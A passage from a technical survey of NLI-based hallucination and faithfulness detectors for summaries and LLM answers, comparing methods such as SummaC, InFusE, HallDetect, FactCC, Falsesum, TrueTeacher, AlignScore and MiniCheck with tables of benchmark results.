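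SummaC-ZS, the simpler version, did better in later tests. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, compared detectors on ten datasets, mostly of text from recent language models, using one fixed threshold. SummaC-ZS had a balanced accuracy of 67.9% and SummaC-Conv 62.1%. The fixed threshold may explain some of the gap, but the order was the same in a comparison by ROC AUC. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, report averages of 63.8 and 60.5 over seven kinds of summary. SummaC-Conv's bin weights, which were trained on altered news summaries, apparently don't transfer well.

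### When splitting helps

Laban and colleagues also varied the size of the pieces. The table shows balanced accuracy for two NLI models, one trained on MNLI alone and the other on both MNLI and VitaminC.

| Source pieces | Summary pieces | MNLI, ZS | MNLI, Conv | With VitaminC, ZS | With VitaminC, Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4% | – | 72.1% | – |
| Whole | Sentence | 57.4% | – | 73.1% | – |
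| Paragraph | Whole | 59.8% | 61.8% | 69.8% | 71.2% |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2% | 64.7% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| Two sentences | Whole | 64.0% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 71.3% |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2% | 73.5% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| Sentence | Whole | 58.7% | 61.1% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3% | 73.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

The MNLI model's score rose from 56.4% on whole texts to 73.5% on two-sentence blocks. Splitting the texts added nearly 15 of those 17 points, and the trained bins added the rest.

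The model with VitaminC gained only 2.6 points, from 72.1% to 74.7%. Without the trained bins, it did best when the article was left whole and only the summary was split. Splitting the source therefore seems to help mainly when a model has difficulty with long premises. VitaminC may not be the cause of the smaller gain, because the two models also differ in architecture (RoBERTa and ALBERT).

Splitting the source into smaller pieces than the summary worked badly. One source sentence can rarely entail a summary of several sentences, so the source pieces should be at least as large as the response pieces.

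The choice of NLI training data made a difference too. These are the results for the larger models, with both texts split into sentences:

| NLI training data | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 66.6% | 62.4% |
| SNLI, MNLI and ANLI | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| MNLI | 70.9% | 73.0% |
| VitaminC | 71.1% | 72.8% |
| MNLI and VitaminC | 72.1% | 74.4% |

SNLI came last, probably because its image captions have little in common with news. The decomposable attention model, which Falke and colleagues had also tested, reached only 56.9% even with splitting, so the early results were disappointing partly because the models were weak.

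A third comparison gave SummaC-Conv different combinations of the three NLI probabilities.

| Probabilities used | MNLI and VitaminC | ANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 74.4% | 69.2% | 72.6% |
| Neutral | 71.2% | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| Contradiction | 72.5% | 69.2% | 72.6% |
| Entailment and neutral | 73.1% | 69.6% | 72.6% |
| Entailment and contradiction | 74.0% | 70.2% | 73.0% |
| Neutral and contradiction | 72.5% | 69.2% | 72.6% |
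| All three | 74.0% | 69.7% | 73.0% |

Entailment alone was never more than a point below the best combination, so a more complicated score adds little. Surprisingly, contradiction alone did equally well for two of the three models, even though a test for contradictions should miss unsupported additions. This may be partly because most of the benchmark's datasets use CNN/Daily Mail summaries, which add less new material than BBC summaries.

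### One model, different premise lengths

In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani tested splitting more cleanly by using one DeBERTa-v3-base model throughout and changing only how it received the source. They evaluated it on 2,000 summaries from HaluEval, a dataset in which ChatGPT wrote plausible but incorrect summaries. About half of the 2,000 were hallucinated, and the median article was 3,458 characters long.

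| Input | Median premise, tokens | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 85 | 50.7 |
| First 800 characters | 168 | 56.7 |
| First 1,600 characters | 329 | 62.9 |
| First 3,200 characters | 629 | 57.7 |
| 800-character chunks, minimum over summary sentences | – | 63.3 |
| 800-character chunks, mean over summary sentences | – | 68.3 |

Longer premises helped until they exceeded the 512 tokens the model was configured for. DeBERTa-v3 can process longer inputs without truncating them, so the drop at 3,200 characters came from worse judgments rather than missing text.

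For the last two rows, Faujdar and Kadvani scored every summary sentence against every chunk and kept the highest score for each sentence. Averaging those scores gave the best result but required about twenty times as many NLI runs. A single pass over the 2,000 summaries took about nine minutes on a laptop, so chunking would take roughly three hours.

Flagging every summary would have given an F1 score of about 0.66, higher than both the minimum (0.648) and the mean (0.623), so the minimum's slight advantage over the mean is no reason to prefer it here.

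The gain from chunks is large, but Faujdar and Kadvani measured it on a single sample of artificial errors and give no confidence intervals. They also didn't tune the chunk size, so another size may work better.

### Evidence in several places

Splitting assumes that one piece of the source contains all the evidence for a claim. Zhang and colleagues tested this by matching words in summary sentences to source sentences. By that rough measure, between 18% and 48% of summary sentences combined material from more than one source sentence, depending on the dataset. At least half of these combinations didn't fit within five consecutive sentences. In government reports and chemistry papers, most spanned 15 sentences or more, so joining neighboring sentences often wouldn't be enough.

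*MiniCheck* gives an example from a television interview. A speaker named Lin says that airlines regard both weather and labor problems as outside their control. Another speaker, Trippler, later responds, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines". According to the summary, experts disagree with the airlines about both, but Trippler accepts their position on the weather. His reply alone doesn't show what that position is, so a model needs both remarks together to check the claim properly.

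Pronouns cause similar trouble when a source is split. Suppose the source reads "Ortiz presented the plan in March. She voted for it in May." On its own, the second sentence doesn't show who voted or for what. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) calls this the main bottleneck in its detector, HallDetect, where pronouns separated from what they refer to lead to false contradictions.

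One remedy is to check the claim again against the whole source. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with an LLM judge instead of an NLI model. In its example, one sentence of a policy limits an extension to the free-trial plan, another limits it to new users who verify their identity, and a third allows one extension of seven days. The response correctly combines all three into one claim. No two-sentence chunk contains enough evidence for that claim, so it fails the check against every chunk and passes only when checked against the whole source.

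Across 408 answers and summaries, the second reading raised recall, the share of hallucinated responses caught, from 65.5% to 71.8%. On a larger set of 2,675, recall also rose, but precision fell and F1 did not change. Since precision didn't rise on either set, the second reading seems to have helped more by catching missed hallucinations than by clearing supported claims that had been wrongly flagged.

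Yu and colleagues also found that chunks can be too small. Precision fell from 77.2% to 63.6% when they shrank the chunks from 25 sentences to 15 with the same overlap. But an NLI model can't simply use the larger chunks, because 25 sentences at about 30 tokens each come to about 750 tokens.

### Building a premise for each claim

A detector can instead collect the relevant sentences from different parts of the source. Schuster and colleagues' SentLI does this by scoring every source sentence against the claim with an NLI model, joining those with the highest entailment and contradiction scores into a new premise, and running the model again. Selecting sentences by these scores has an advantage over searching for similar wording, because a sentence such as "We discuss later whether the drug is safe" closely resembles the claim that the drug is safe but is no evidence for or against it.

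The number of sentences in SentLI's new premise is fixed, although claims need different amounts of evidence. InFusE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, lets it vary:

1. Score each source sentence against the summary sentence in both directions, and add the two entailment scores.
2. Rank the source sentences by this total.
3. Start with the top sentence as the premise and add the others one at a time, running the NLI model after each addition.
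4. Stop when the neutral probability no longer falls, and use the entailment score from the step before.

If the neutral probability goes from 0.80 to 0.35 to 0.20 and then rises to 0.28, for example, InFusE uses the first three sentences. A falling neutral probability means the premise is becoming more informative, whether for or against the claim. The reverse direction in the first step helps find partial evidence, because a source sentence that supports half of a summary sentence doesn't entail it but may well be entailed by it.

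The table gives ROC AUC for each kind of summary. For the last column, a T5 model first splits each summary sentence into shorter ones.

| Summaries | Whole document | SummaC-ZS | SentLI | InFusE | InFusE, shorter sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 72.8 | 70.3 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 64.4 | 74.5 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 73.3 |
| Chemistry papers | 50.2 | 54.4 | 50.1 | 54.1 | 59.3 |
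| Meetings | 37.1 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| Scientific papers | 62.8 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 71.4 | 73.9 |
| Government reports | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| News from several articles | 44.8 | 50.2 | 46.6 | 53.2 | 49.4 |
| Average | 58.7 | 63.8 | 62.6 | 65.8 | 66.1 |

InFusE's average is about two points above SummaC-ZS's, a modest gain given that it doubles the number of first-stage runs and then adds more. The bottom five tasks have only 563 summaries in total, and on three of those every method is close to guessing. The whole-document results are also lower than they need to be, because Zhang and colleagues split documents that were too long for the model into chunks and averaged the chunks' scores. This obscures evidence, as averaging over source sentences did in SummaC.

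Even with a better premise, a model can still rely on shared words. InFusE gave scores close to 1 to some unfaithful sentences that differed from the source by only a few words or in word order.

### Several chunk sizes and a penalty for contradiction

HallDetect, from August 2026, tries several chunk sizes at once. A language model of seven to nine billion parameters breaks the response into at most ten claims. The detector divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, for up to 31 overlapping chunks, and DeBERTa-v3-large compares each claim with every chunk. The score for a claim $c_i$ is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability, which may come from different chunks $k$:

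$$s_i = \max_k p(\text{entailment} \mid k, c_i) - \max_k p(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c_i)$$

Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with made-up probabilities for a news story in which a council approves a rail extension, Mayor Ortiz praises it, and a council member votes against it.

| Claim | Highest entailment | Highest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the line | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
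| Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole response. Otherwise, it takes the geometric mean of the $n$ claim scores (the $n$th root of their product) and flags the response if the result is 0.5 or lower. A low score lowers the geometric mean more than it would lower an ordinary average.

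This rule is stricter about contradictions than about unsupported additions. HallDetect flags the parking claim only because the claim's contradiction probability exceeds its entailment probability. If the contradiction probability were 0.01 and the entailment probability 0.03, with nearly all the probability on neutral, the claim would score 0.02. In a response with three other claims that each score 0.9, the geometric mean would be 0.35, and HallDetect would flag the response. With nine such claims, the mean would be 0.62 and the response would pass.

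On a set of labelled CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the same DeBERTa model applied to whole texts caught 52% of the hallucinated summaries, and 83% of its flags were correct. HallDetect caught 96% to 100%, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. Checking ten claims against 31 chunks creates 310 chances to find a contradiction by mistake, which may explain many of the false alarms. On dialogue summaries, nearly four in five of HallDetect's flags were wrong.

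The comparison doesn't show what raised the recall, because HallDetect differs from the whole-text baseline in its use of claims and chunks and in its rule for combining scores. A stricter threshold might also have raised the baseline's recall. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of claims and chunks.

### Neutral sentences in the evidence

A rule for combining evidence can also bring back the mistake of dropping the neutral label. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, checked scientific claims against the five most relevant sentences of a source, giving DeBERTa one sentence at a time. They compared three rules on 166 development claims:

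- Using only the most relevant sentence gave an F1 score of 0.571.
- Taking the highest entailment and contradiction probabilities from the five sentences gave 0.645.
- Adding up each probability over the five sentences, weighted by relevance, gave 0.724.

The third rule divides the entailment total by the sum of the entailment and contradiction totals. It leaves out the neutral scores so that four irrelevant sentences can't outweigh one that supports the claim. The detector outputs "support" if the ratio is at least 0.52, "contradict" if it is at most 0.48, and "not enough evidence" only if it falls between the two.

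Half of the 2,035 test claims had that third label, but no development claim did, so the tuning couldn't reveal the problem. The detector's F1 score on the test set, averaged over the three labels, was 0.316, compared with 0.794 for Qwen3 8B, a language model given the same sentences. The rule probably explains much of this gap, although Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues present NLI models as weak when evidence spans several sentences. The second rule avoids the flaw because it requires the entailment probability itself to pass a threshold, and irrelevant sentences still can't dilute that probability.

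### Atomic claims

Sentences in a response can also be split into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to contain a single fact. One summary in Zhang and colleagues' study reported that Lufthansa had launched a new legal challenge against a pilots' strike, which could lead to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. The source article supports the legal challenge but not the number of flights. No source sentence scored well against the whole summary sentence. After the sentence was split, the best score for the legal challenge was more than ten times higher, while the score for the cancellations stayed low.

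The evidence is mixed on whether checking smaller claims improves detection. *MiniCheck* reports a test in which a language model broke each sentence into atomic facts, typically two to four, and a sentence counted as supported only if all its facts were supported. A separate test used decontextualization, which rewrites a claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points.

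| Detector | Atomic facts | Decontextualization |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| AlignScore | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| QAFactEval | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | −3.3 | −1.3 |

Splitting sentences into atomic facts changed accuracy by between −3.3 and +1.2 points and multiplied the cost by two to four. The best small detector, MiniCheck's Flan-T5, became less accurate. It had already learned from synthetic training data to check several facts in a sentence, so it may have had less to gain.

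Errors in judging single facts are another likely cause. In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) split SNLI hypotheses into facts and required the premise to entail all of them, so one wrong verdict could change the answer. A DeBERTa-base model's accuracy fell only from 92.38% to 91.65%, but 89% of the hypotheses contained just one fact. If the results for those stayed the same, accuracy on the others fell by about seven points.

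Huang also tried adding up each label's probabilities over all the facts and choosing the label with the highest total. This keeps a single error by the model from deciding the label, but it also lets a single error in the response go undetected. If two facts have an entailment probability of 0.9 and a third has a contradiction probability of 0.9, the response is still labeled as entailment.

The effect of splitting also depends on the type of summary. In the InFusE results, splitting summary sentences into shorter ones raised ROC AUC by five points on chemistry papers, where summary sentences contain a lot of information. It lowered ROC AUC by three points on CNN/Daily Mail, where the sentences are already short and close to the source.

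Decontextualization never improved the average, although GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. Tang, Laban and Durrett suggest that a model can often infer what a pronoun refers to when the source is about the same subject. They still recommend decontextualization for systems that must first search for a source, because a search for "she voted for it" is unlikely to find the right document.

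Atomic claims are similarly useful in search, and they also show an editor which detail is wrong. If that is their only purpose, a developer can check whole sentences first and split only those the detector flags.

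## Further training on generation errors

The alternative to splitting the input is to fine-tune the NLI model again, on sources of realistic length and responses with the kinds of mistakes that language models make. The training procedure stays the same, usually with two labels, supported and unsupported. Labelled hallucinations are scarce, so researchers have looked for ways to generate examples automatically, but each method introduces quirks that the model can learn.

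### Editing article sentences by rule

Kryściński and colleagues made just over a million training examples for FactCC from CNN/Daily Mail articles, without human labels. They picked random sentences from an article to serve as supported claims. They reworded some by translating them into another language and back, then used simple rules to create unsupported versions.

| Rule | Original | Unsupported version |
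|---|---|---|
| Swap a name | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
| Swap a number | The $12.6 million lien | The $3.45 million lien |
| Swap a pronoun | His estranged wife | Your estranged wife |
| Add or remove "not" | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |

This makes the training data more like the task, because the premise is a whole article and the errors mostly involve names, numbers and pronouns, as they do in real summaries. FactCC beat the MNLI model by 21 points on CNN/Daily Mail summaries, but it scored 54.1% on BBC summaries, six points below the MNLI model.

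The supported examples probably explain much of that drop. They are single sentences from the article, copied or lightly reworded, so none of them is a faithful claim that condenses several sentences. Kryściński and colleagues found that FactCC often failed on heavily reworded claims, especially when the evidence was spread across the article. It also missed errors of time and common sense, which their rules don't produce.

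The unsupported examples, meanwhile, contain errors that summarizers are unlikely to make, such as naming Bordeaux as a coach or writing "your estranged wife" in a news story. A reader can spot both errors without the article. Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *Falsesum*, trained RoBERTa-base on the claims alone, and it predicted FactCC's labels with 82% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label.

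Editing by rule lets the developer know exactly which words changed. Kryściński and colleagues used this to train a second version that highlights the suspect words in the claim and the relevant passage in the article. Annotators who saw the highlights worked 21% faster. Their agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Generating plausible errors

Falsesum replaces the rules with a language model that writes the errors. The procedure of Utama and colleagues has four steps:

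1. Take a sentence from a human-written summary, and extract phrases describing who did what from both the sentence and the article.
2. Blank out some of the phrases in the summary sentence.
3. Train T5-base to restore the original sentence, using the remaining words and a shuffled list of phrases.
4. Give the trained model new sentences, with the correct phrases removed from the list, so that it has to fill the blanks with something else.

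A code in the input specifies which of two types of error the model should generate. For an intrinsic error, the model reuses phrases from the article. For example, it changed "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" to "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". For an extrinsic error, it adds information that isn't in the article, as when it changed a sentence about an alliance pressing for action at a climate conference to one about the alliance's plans to limit emissions.

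The untouched summary sentences serve as supported examples, so examples with either label have a similar style. A RoBERTa-base model that saw only the claims was 69% accurate on this dataset, compared with 82% on FactCC's. The wording therefore reveals less about the labels than it does in FactCC's data, but 69% is still far enough above 50% to show that it reveals some of them.

Utama and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on MNLI plus 100,000 examples from one other dataset. The scores are averages over four sets of labelled summaries. Three sets were scored by balanced accuracy, and the fourth by how often the first-ranked summary was correct.

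| Added to MNLI | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.4 |
| ANLI | 53.2 |
| DocNLI | 55.4 |
| FactCC | 69.0 |
| Falsesum | 74.2 |

An MNLI model that read the article one sentence at a time scored 66.6, so splitting alone achieves much of the gain but requires many more runs. Falsesum's examples still add more than seven points to that score. ANLI and DocNLI barely help here even though their premises are longer, further evidence that premise length is not the main problem.

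Some of the sentences generated as errors are supported by the article. Utama and colleagues checked 200 by hand and found that the article failed to support 86% of the intrinsic errors and 81% of the extrinsic ones. Sometimes the model had generated the missing phrase or one with the same meaning. In an example from Gekhman and colleagues, Falsesum changed a fire engine "nearly swallowed by sinkhole" to one nearly swallowed by water. The article calls the sinkhole waterlogged, so the new sentence is arguably true, and training on it teaches the detector to reject a fair paraphrase.

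### Labelling real summaries with a larger model

Gekhman and colleagues collected real model errors instead of imitating them. For TrueTeacher, they fine-tuned T5 models of five sizes to write summaries, ran them on CNN/Daily Mail articles, and used FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to label each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. This produced 1.4 million examples. Most of the errors came from the weak summarizers. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of T5-small's summaries inconsistent, but only 14% of T5-11B's.

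The mistakes in model-written text are more varied than those introduced by editing, and they include some that a rule for swapping names or numbers would never produce. In the story about the fire engine, for example, one model wrote that a single firefighter had rescued the truck and that the incident had caused extensive flooding. In the article, a whole crew was at work and the flooding came before the incident.

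The artefacts in this training data come from the labelling model. Experts agreed with 89 of 100 labels. They found 10 errors among the 50 summaries that FLAN-PaLM had labelled consistent, but only one among the 50 it had labelled inconsistent. A detector trained on these labels may learn to accept the same kinds of inconsistent summaries.

T5-11B trained on ANLI and the full TrueTeacher set averaged 87.8 ROC AUC on *TRUE*'s summarization datasets, higher than both its larger teacher, FLAN-PaLM (84.9), and T5-11B trained on ANLI alone (82.7).

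To control for the amount of data, Gekhman and colleagues also trained T5-11B on 100,000 examples from each method, all based on CNN/Daily Mail articles. The table shows average ROC AUC on summaries of CNN/Daily Mail and BBC articles.

| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| FactCC and ANLI | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 69.7 |
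| Falsesum and ANLI | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 85.7 |
| TrueTeacher and ANLI | 87.9 | 86.0 |

Falsesum matches TrueTeacher on CNN/Daily Mail, the source of its training examples, but falls far behind on the other news source. The original Falsesum evaluation was unlikely to show this gap because most of its test summaries also came from CNN/Daily Mail. Developers who train a model on altered summaries from one source should test it on another before relying on it.

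TrueTeacher was the only method to beat training on ANLI alone on BBC articles, but the test may favor it because its summarizers were trained on BBC summaries. They produced summaries in that style even for CNN articles. Falsesum's examples included neither BBC articles nor BBC-style summaries.

Gekhman and colleagues then separated the effect of the labels from that of the summaries. All the versions below include ANLI, and the scores are averages for T5-11B over the five summarization datasets.

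| Summaries | Labels | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Falsesum | Falsesum | 80.8 |
| Falsesum | FLAN-PaLM | 85.3 |
| TrueTeacher | FLAN-PaLM, with random errors added to match Falsesum's accuracy | 85.5 |
| TrueTeacher | FLAN-PaLM | 86.4 |

Better labels and real summaries helped about equally, and either one alone gave most of the total gain. Someone with a set of altered summaries could therefore get much of the benefit by having a strong model relabel them. Discarding TrueTeacher's doubtful labels left a more accurate set but didn't improve the detector.

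TrueTeacher also works in languages that lack the phrase-extraction tools Falsesum needs. Training a multilingual T5 on additional examples in English, French, Spanish and German improved its results in 35 of 45 languages.

### Teaching a model to ignore small talk

In dialogue, part of the mismatch comes from the labelling rules rather than the errors. For example, annotators accepted the response "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes", which an NLI model may reject because of its personal remark. To address this, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, added one of ten stock phrases, chosen at random, to the start of every ANLI hypothesis. The phrases included "I am not sure, but", "Here is what I know:" and "I love that!" They kept the original labels and trained a DeBERTa-large NLI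 model on both the old and new versions.

Further training on generation errors raised ROC AUC by an average of 1.6 points across nine *TRUE* datasets. The score rose by 4.2 points on the Q² dialogues and 3.3 on DialFact, but fell by 1.0 on BEGIN.

To see why, Steen and colleagues measured how scores varied with the word "I". On the Q² dialogues, the original model gave lower scores to responses containing "I" (a rank correlation of −0.32), although the human labels were almost uncorrelated with the word (−0.03). On BEGIN, the human labels were also negatively correlated with "I" (−0.35), so penalizing the word improves a detector's results there. They attribute the correlation in BEGIN's labels to GPT-2, which wrote more first-person responses than T5 and also more unfaithful ones. BEGIN also counts personal opinions as hallucinations, which may contribute.

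The detector may learn to ignore personal remarks that an operator would want to catch, such as a chatbot's invented memories. The method's benefit also depends somewhat on the list of phrases. Steen and colleagues retrained the model ten times with five randomly chosen phrases instead of ten. With two other scoring changes already in place, the shorter lists added 0.6 points on average, compared with 1.1 for the full list.

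The other two changes need no new training data:

- Subtracting the contradiction probability from the entailment probability added 1.9 points.
- Running the model 15 times with random parts of the network switched off, and averaging the results, added 0.8.

With all three changes, the average rose from 79.8 to 83.2. T5-11B, which has about thirty times as many parameters, scored 81.5 after training on ANLI.

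Nearly all of the gain from subtraction came from dialogue, where scores rose by 9.1 points on DialFact and 6.5 on Q². The original model gave many faithful responses an entailment score near zero, mostly because it classified them as neutral. Nearly all the responses it classified as contradictory were unfaithful. Giving neutral responses partial credit makes sense when much of the neutral material is harmless conversation. On MNBM's BBC summaries, where neutral usually means an invented detail, subtraction lowered the score slightly.

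### Mixing many tasks

AlignScore is a RoBERTa-large model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks: NLI, fact-checking, question answering, paraphrase, sentence similarity, information retrieval and summarization. Its developers converted each example into a context, a claim and a label. These tasks cover more subjects and text lengths than entailment data alone, but the conversion introduces errors.

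*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) traces some of these problems to the question-answering data, which often contains only correct answers. To get wrong ones, AlignScore's developers masked the correct answer in the passage and had a T5 model fill the gap. Many of its guesses matched or nearly matched the correct answer, so the training set labelled true claims as unsupported. The model that turned questions and answers into statements also wrote poor sentences.

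Wang and colleagues removed the near-duplicate answers, dropped four datasets and kept at most 20,000 examples from each of the others. RoBERTa trained on the resulting 452,000 examples averaged 84.1 ROC AUC over three benchmarks, slightly above the 83.2 of AlignScore, which was trained on ten times as much data.

They also found that AlignScore was sensitive to formatting and insensitive to small changes in names. It gave a score of 0.98 to a claim that the Blue Ridge Mountains are typically 2,000 feet high, but 0.02 to the same claim with "2000" instead of "2,000". When they changed Archduchess Marie Louise to "Mari Louze" in another claim, it still scored 0.97.

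To improve the detector's handling of names and numbers, Wang and colleagues trained it on about 40,000 further examples in which Mistral-7B had altered or rephrased them. On a held-out set of altered names, ROC AUC rose from 64.0 to 84.8, but the average over the three benchmarks rose only from 86.0 to 86.4. Some of the changes, such as "Dee Smith" to "Dee Smyth", look more like typing errors than false claims, so a detector trained on them may flag harmless misspellings.

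### One claim through MiniCheck

A claim in a model's answer often combines several facts, and the evidence for each may be in several sentences. *MiniCheck* describes two ways to build training examples that require a model to check every fact and combine the evidence. The first starts with a human-written claim and creates documents for it. An invented example of such a claim is "Ada Reyes founded the museum and ran it until 1998."

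1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts. Here they are that Reyes founded the museum and that she ran it until 1998.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which support it only in combination. For the founding, these could be "The town's first woman doctor founded the museum" and "Ada Reyes was the first woman to practise medicine in the town." For the date, they could be "Reyes ran the museum until her seventieth birthday" and "She turned seventy in 1998."
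3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes the content of all four sentences without stating the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out, such as the one that dates her seventieth birthday. It then checks whether the missing fact still follows from the other sentence in the pair and the other facts. If it doesn't, the new document becomes an unsupported example.
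5. The facts are recombined into smaller claims. A claim with $n$ facts gives $2^n - 1$ combinations, so this one gives three.

| Claim | Full document | Document without the birthday's date |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes founded the museum. | Supported | Supported |
| Reyes ran the museum until 1998. | Supported | Unsupported |
| Reyes founded the museum and ran it until 1998. | Supported | Unsupported |

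The last two claims appear with both labels, as in VitaminC, so the model can't infer the label from the claim's wording alone. Word overlap also helps little, because the two documents share most of their content. In the last row, the model has to detect that only one of the two facts is supported.

GPT-4 wrote all of these documents, so they may not read like real sources. The second method starts with human-written documents instead. It divides each document into three parts and has GPT-4 summarize each part in one sentence, which serves as a claim. It then removes sentences one at a time from the part each claim summarizes and automatically checks which facts in the claim the remaining text still supports. It also pairs each claim with the other two parts of the document, which cover the same subject but may not contain the evidence.

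Each method produced about 7,000 examples. The elaborate construction seems to matter. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 to write documents that did or did not support a claim, or to insert errors into summaries, models trained on the output did poorly on held-out examples from the full procedures, and one did worse than chance. Models trained on either full method did better than existing detectors on examples from the other.

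The automatic labels are sometimes wrong. Three of the researchers labelled 40 examples from each method and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched theirs for 80% of the examples that began with a claim and 78% of those that began with a document, though with so few examples the true rates could easily be ten points higher or lower. The researchers' own first labels, before discussion, were 85% and 88% accurate, so the automatic labels are not much less accurate than those of a single careful annotator.

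Many of the disputed cases were plausible inferences. One claim was that a woman had lived with and later married James Ballard in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge. The generated document mentioned only that the couple lived there after the wedding. A reader might assume they married there, but the document doesn't confirm it. Training on such claims labeled "supported" would bring back the loose standard of ordinary entailment data.

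### Testing on errors from language models

To test the result, the researchers combined ten existing datasets into LLM-AggreFact. Human annotators labelled all of the claims, and nobody inserted errors artificially.

| Datasets | Claims to check | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact (CNN and XSum) | Summaries from fine-tuned models | News articles |
| TofuEval (MediaSum and MeetingBank) | Summaries from six large language models | Interviews and council meetings |
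| ClaimVerify, LFQA, ExpertQA | Answers to questions and search queries | Mostly documents retrieved before answering |
| REVEAL, FactCheck-GPT | Reasoning steps and answers from language models | Evidence found after the answer |
| WiCE | Sentences from Wikipedia | The pages they cite |

The collection is closer to current uses than a set of news summaries, but it mixes two tasks. In REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT, as in the setting Rawte and colleagues studied, "unsupported" means only that evidence found afterwards doesn't confirm the claim.

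The scores below are average balanced accuracy over the ten datasets with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Parameters | Fine-tuning examples | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on six NLI datasets | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0% |
| Flan-T5-Large trained on all of ANLI | 770 million | 163,000 | 61.4% |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 355 million | 35,000 | 72.6% |
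| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 355 million | 14,000 after AlignScore's training | 72.7% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% |

The first model is Google's successor to the ANLI detector in *TRUE*. It has fourteen times as many parameters as MiniCheck's Flan-T5, and Google trained it on nearly fifty times as many examples, but it scored almost 14 points lower. GPT-4, a leading LLM judge at the time, scored 75.3%. Much stronger models have since replaced it.

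In an ablation, the researchers trained the same model without parts of the data to show where the improvement came from. They started with 21,000 ANLI examples that the models used to collect that dataset had misclassified.

| Training data for Flan-T5-Large | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| ANLI examples only | 59.9% |
| With documents generated from claims | 71.5% |
| With claims generated from documents | 72.7% |
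| With both | 74.7% |

Training on either set of 7,000 examples raised accuracy by more than 11 points, and adding the other set raised it by another two or three. Part of this gain comes from scores that fit the classification threshold better, rather than from an improved ability to detect hallucinations, since tuning the threshold for each dataset would have raised the ANLI-only model's accuracy to 69.1%. Using more ANLI data did not produce a similar gain, as the model trained on all of ANLI scored only 61.4%.

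*FactCG* (2025) extends the idea of combining evidence by using graphs to create multi-hop examples, in which a detector has to link several facts to check a claim. The gains from its synthetic data are smaller than MiniCheck's. Leaving out both of its synthetic sets lowered the RoBERTa version's average over eleven datasets by 1.85 points, and leaving out either one lowered it by about 0.7. The effect varied by dataset, with scores falling 8.1 points on CNN summaries and 4.4 on WiCE but rising 1.4 on FactCheck-GPT. These losses depend on the rest of the training data, so they don't show that multi-hop examples are less useful than MiniCheck's.

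### Whether the entailment stage still helps

MiniCheck's ablation never removes ANLI, and Flan-T5 had already been trained on entailment data, so the ablation can't show whether a developer with good task data still needs the entailment stage. Gekhman and colleagues came closest to a controlled test by training T5 on each synthetic dataset with and without ANLI. FactEdit replaces phrases in human-written summaries with a language model's less likely guesses. The scores are average ROC AUC on *TRUE*'s summarization datasets.

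| Synthetic data | T5-base, alone | T5-base, with ANLI | T5-11B, alone | T5-11B, with ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactEdit | 60.2 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 78.4 |
| FactCC | 72.7 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 82.4 |
| DocNLI | 72.5 | 76.1 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
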